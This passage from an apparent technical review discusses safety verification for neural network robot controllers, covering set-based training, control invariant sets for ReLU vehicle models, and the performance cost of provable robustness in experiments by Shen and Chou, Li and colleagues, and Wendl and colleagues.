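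In simulation, Shen and Chou compared three combinations: the new planner with networks trained for small sets, an ordinary planner with the same networks, and an ordinary planner with ordinary networks. All three did about equally well with small disturbances or none. With large disturbances, the first combination succeeded most often, and the third did much worse, especially with the quadrotor. In one failed run, the ordinary planner moved the pusher too close to the block, touched it by accident and could not recover. They did not test the new planner with ordinary networks, so the results do not show how much the new planner alone would have helped.

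In the hardware trial, a Kuka robot arm pushed the real block. The program planned about ten times per second, or five with the derivative-based adjustment. Shen and Chou call this evaluation qualitative. It shows that the computation is fast enough for a real robot, but it gives no success rate or comparison with an ordinary planner.

The score also treats safety as a cost. If every candidate is unsafe, the one with the lowest score still wins, and a safe plan now does not ensure that a safe plan will exist at the next step. The road car in the previous section avoided this problem by always keeping a verified fail-safe manoeuvre. Li, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility*, solve it with a set from which the planner can always find another safe action. They compute it in advance for a ReLU network that models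 the vehicle:

1. Divide the safe states into small boxes.
2. Keep the boxes for which the program can show that, from every state in the box, some permitted action leads back into the remaining set.
3. Repeat until no more boxes drop out.

The number of boxes is finite, so the procedure must end. If any boxes remain, the planner only has to choose actions that keep the predicted state inside them, and at least one such action always exists. The set does not depend on a particular controller, so the planner can also pursue other goals. Li and colleagues demonstrated the method in a simulated lane-keeping task. But the number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and the guarantee again holds only for the learned model.

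### What provability costs

A penalty on set size can discourage useful behaviour. Take the system x⁺ = x + u with the controller u = −kx, where x starts between −1 and 1 and the target is zero. With k = 0, the set of commands has width zero, but the state never gets closer to the target. With k = 1, the commands range from −1 to 1, and the state reaches the target in one step. Penalizing the size of the command set therefore favours a passive controller, while penalizing the size of the state set favours an active one. Wendl and colleagues penalize the command set in the version of their method that needs less computation, and Shen and Chou penalize the state set.

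The experiments are consistent with this. In Wendl and colleagues' test with a drone that moves only up and down, the controller with the strongest guarantee flew more slowly and reached its goal later. Ordinary training did better when there was little or no measurement error. Shifting part of the penalty from the commands to the critic's estimate recovered much of the lost performance and kept most of the robustness. A very strong penalty slowed training or prevented it from finding a good controller.

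Training with sets does not always reduce performance. The set-trained hopping robot did better than the ordinary one in its worst runs, even without disturbances. In the navigation task, both controllers meet the same requirement, although the competition does not measure how smoothly or efficiently the robot drives. Shen and Chou's networks lost a little accuracy in normal conditions and did better under large disturbances. An engineer therefore has to judge how large the real disturbances will be, because a network may fail when errors are larger than those it was trained for, but training it for errors that never occur reduces speed without any benefit.

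The comparison also changes if a runtime monitor supervises the controller. On the narrow track in the previous section, the monitor overrode the racing car's learned controllers most of the time. A somewhat slower controller with tighter reachable sets might finish such a track sooner if the monitor overrides it less often. Neither Wendl and colleagues nor Shen and Chou tested such a controller with a runtime monitor.
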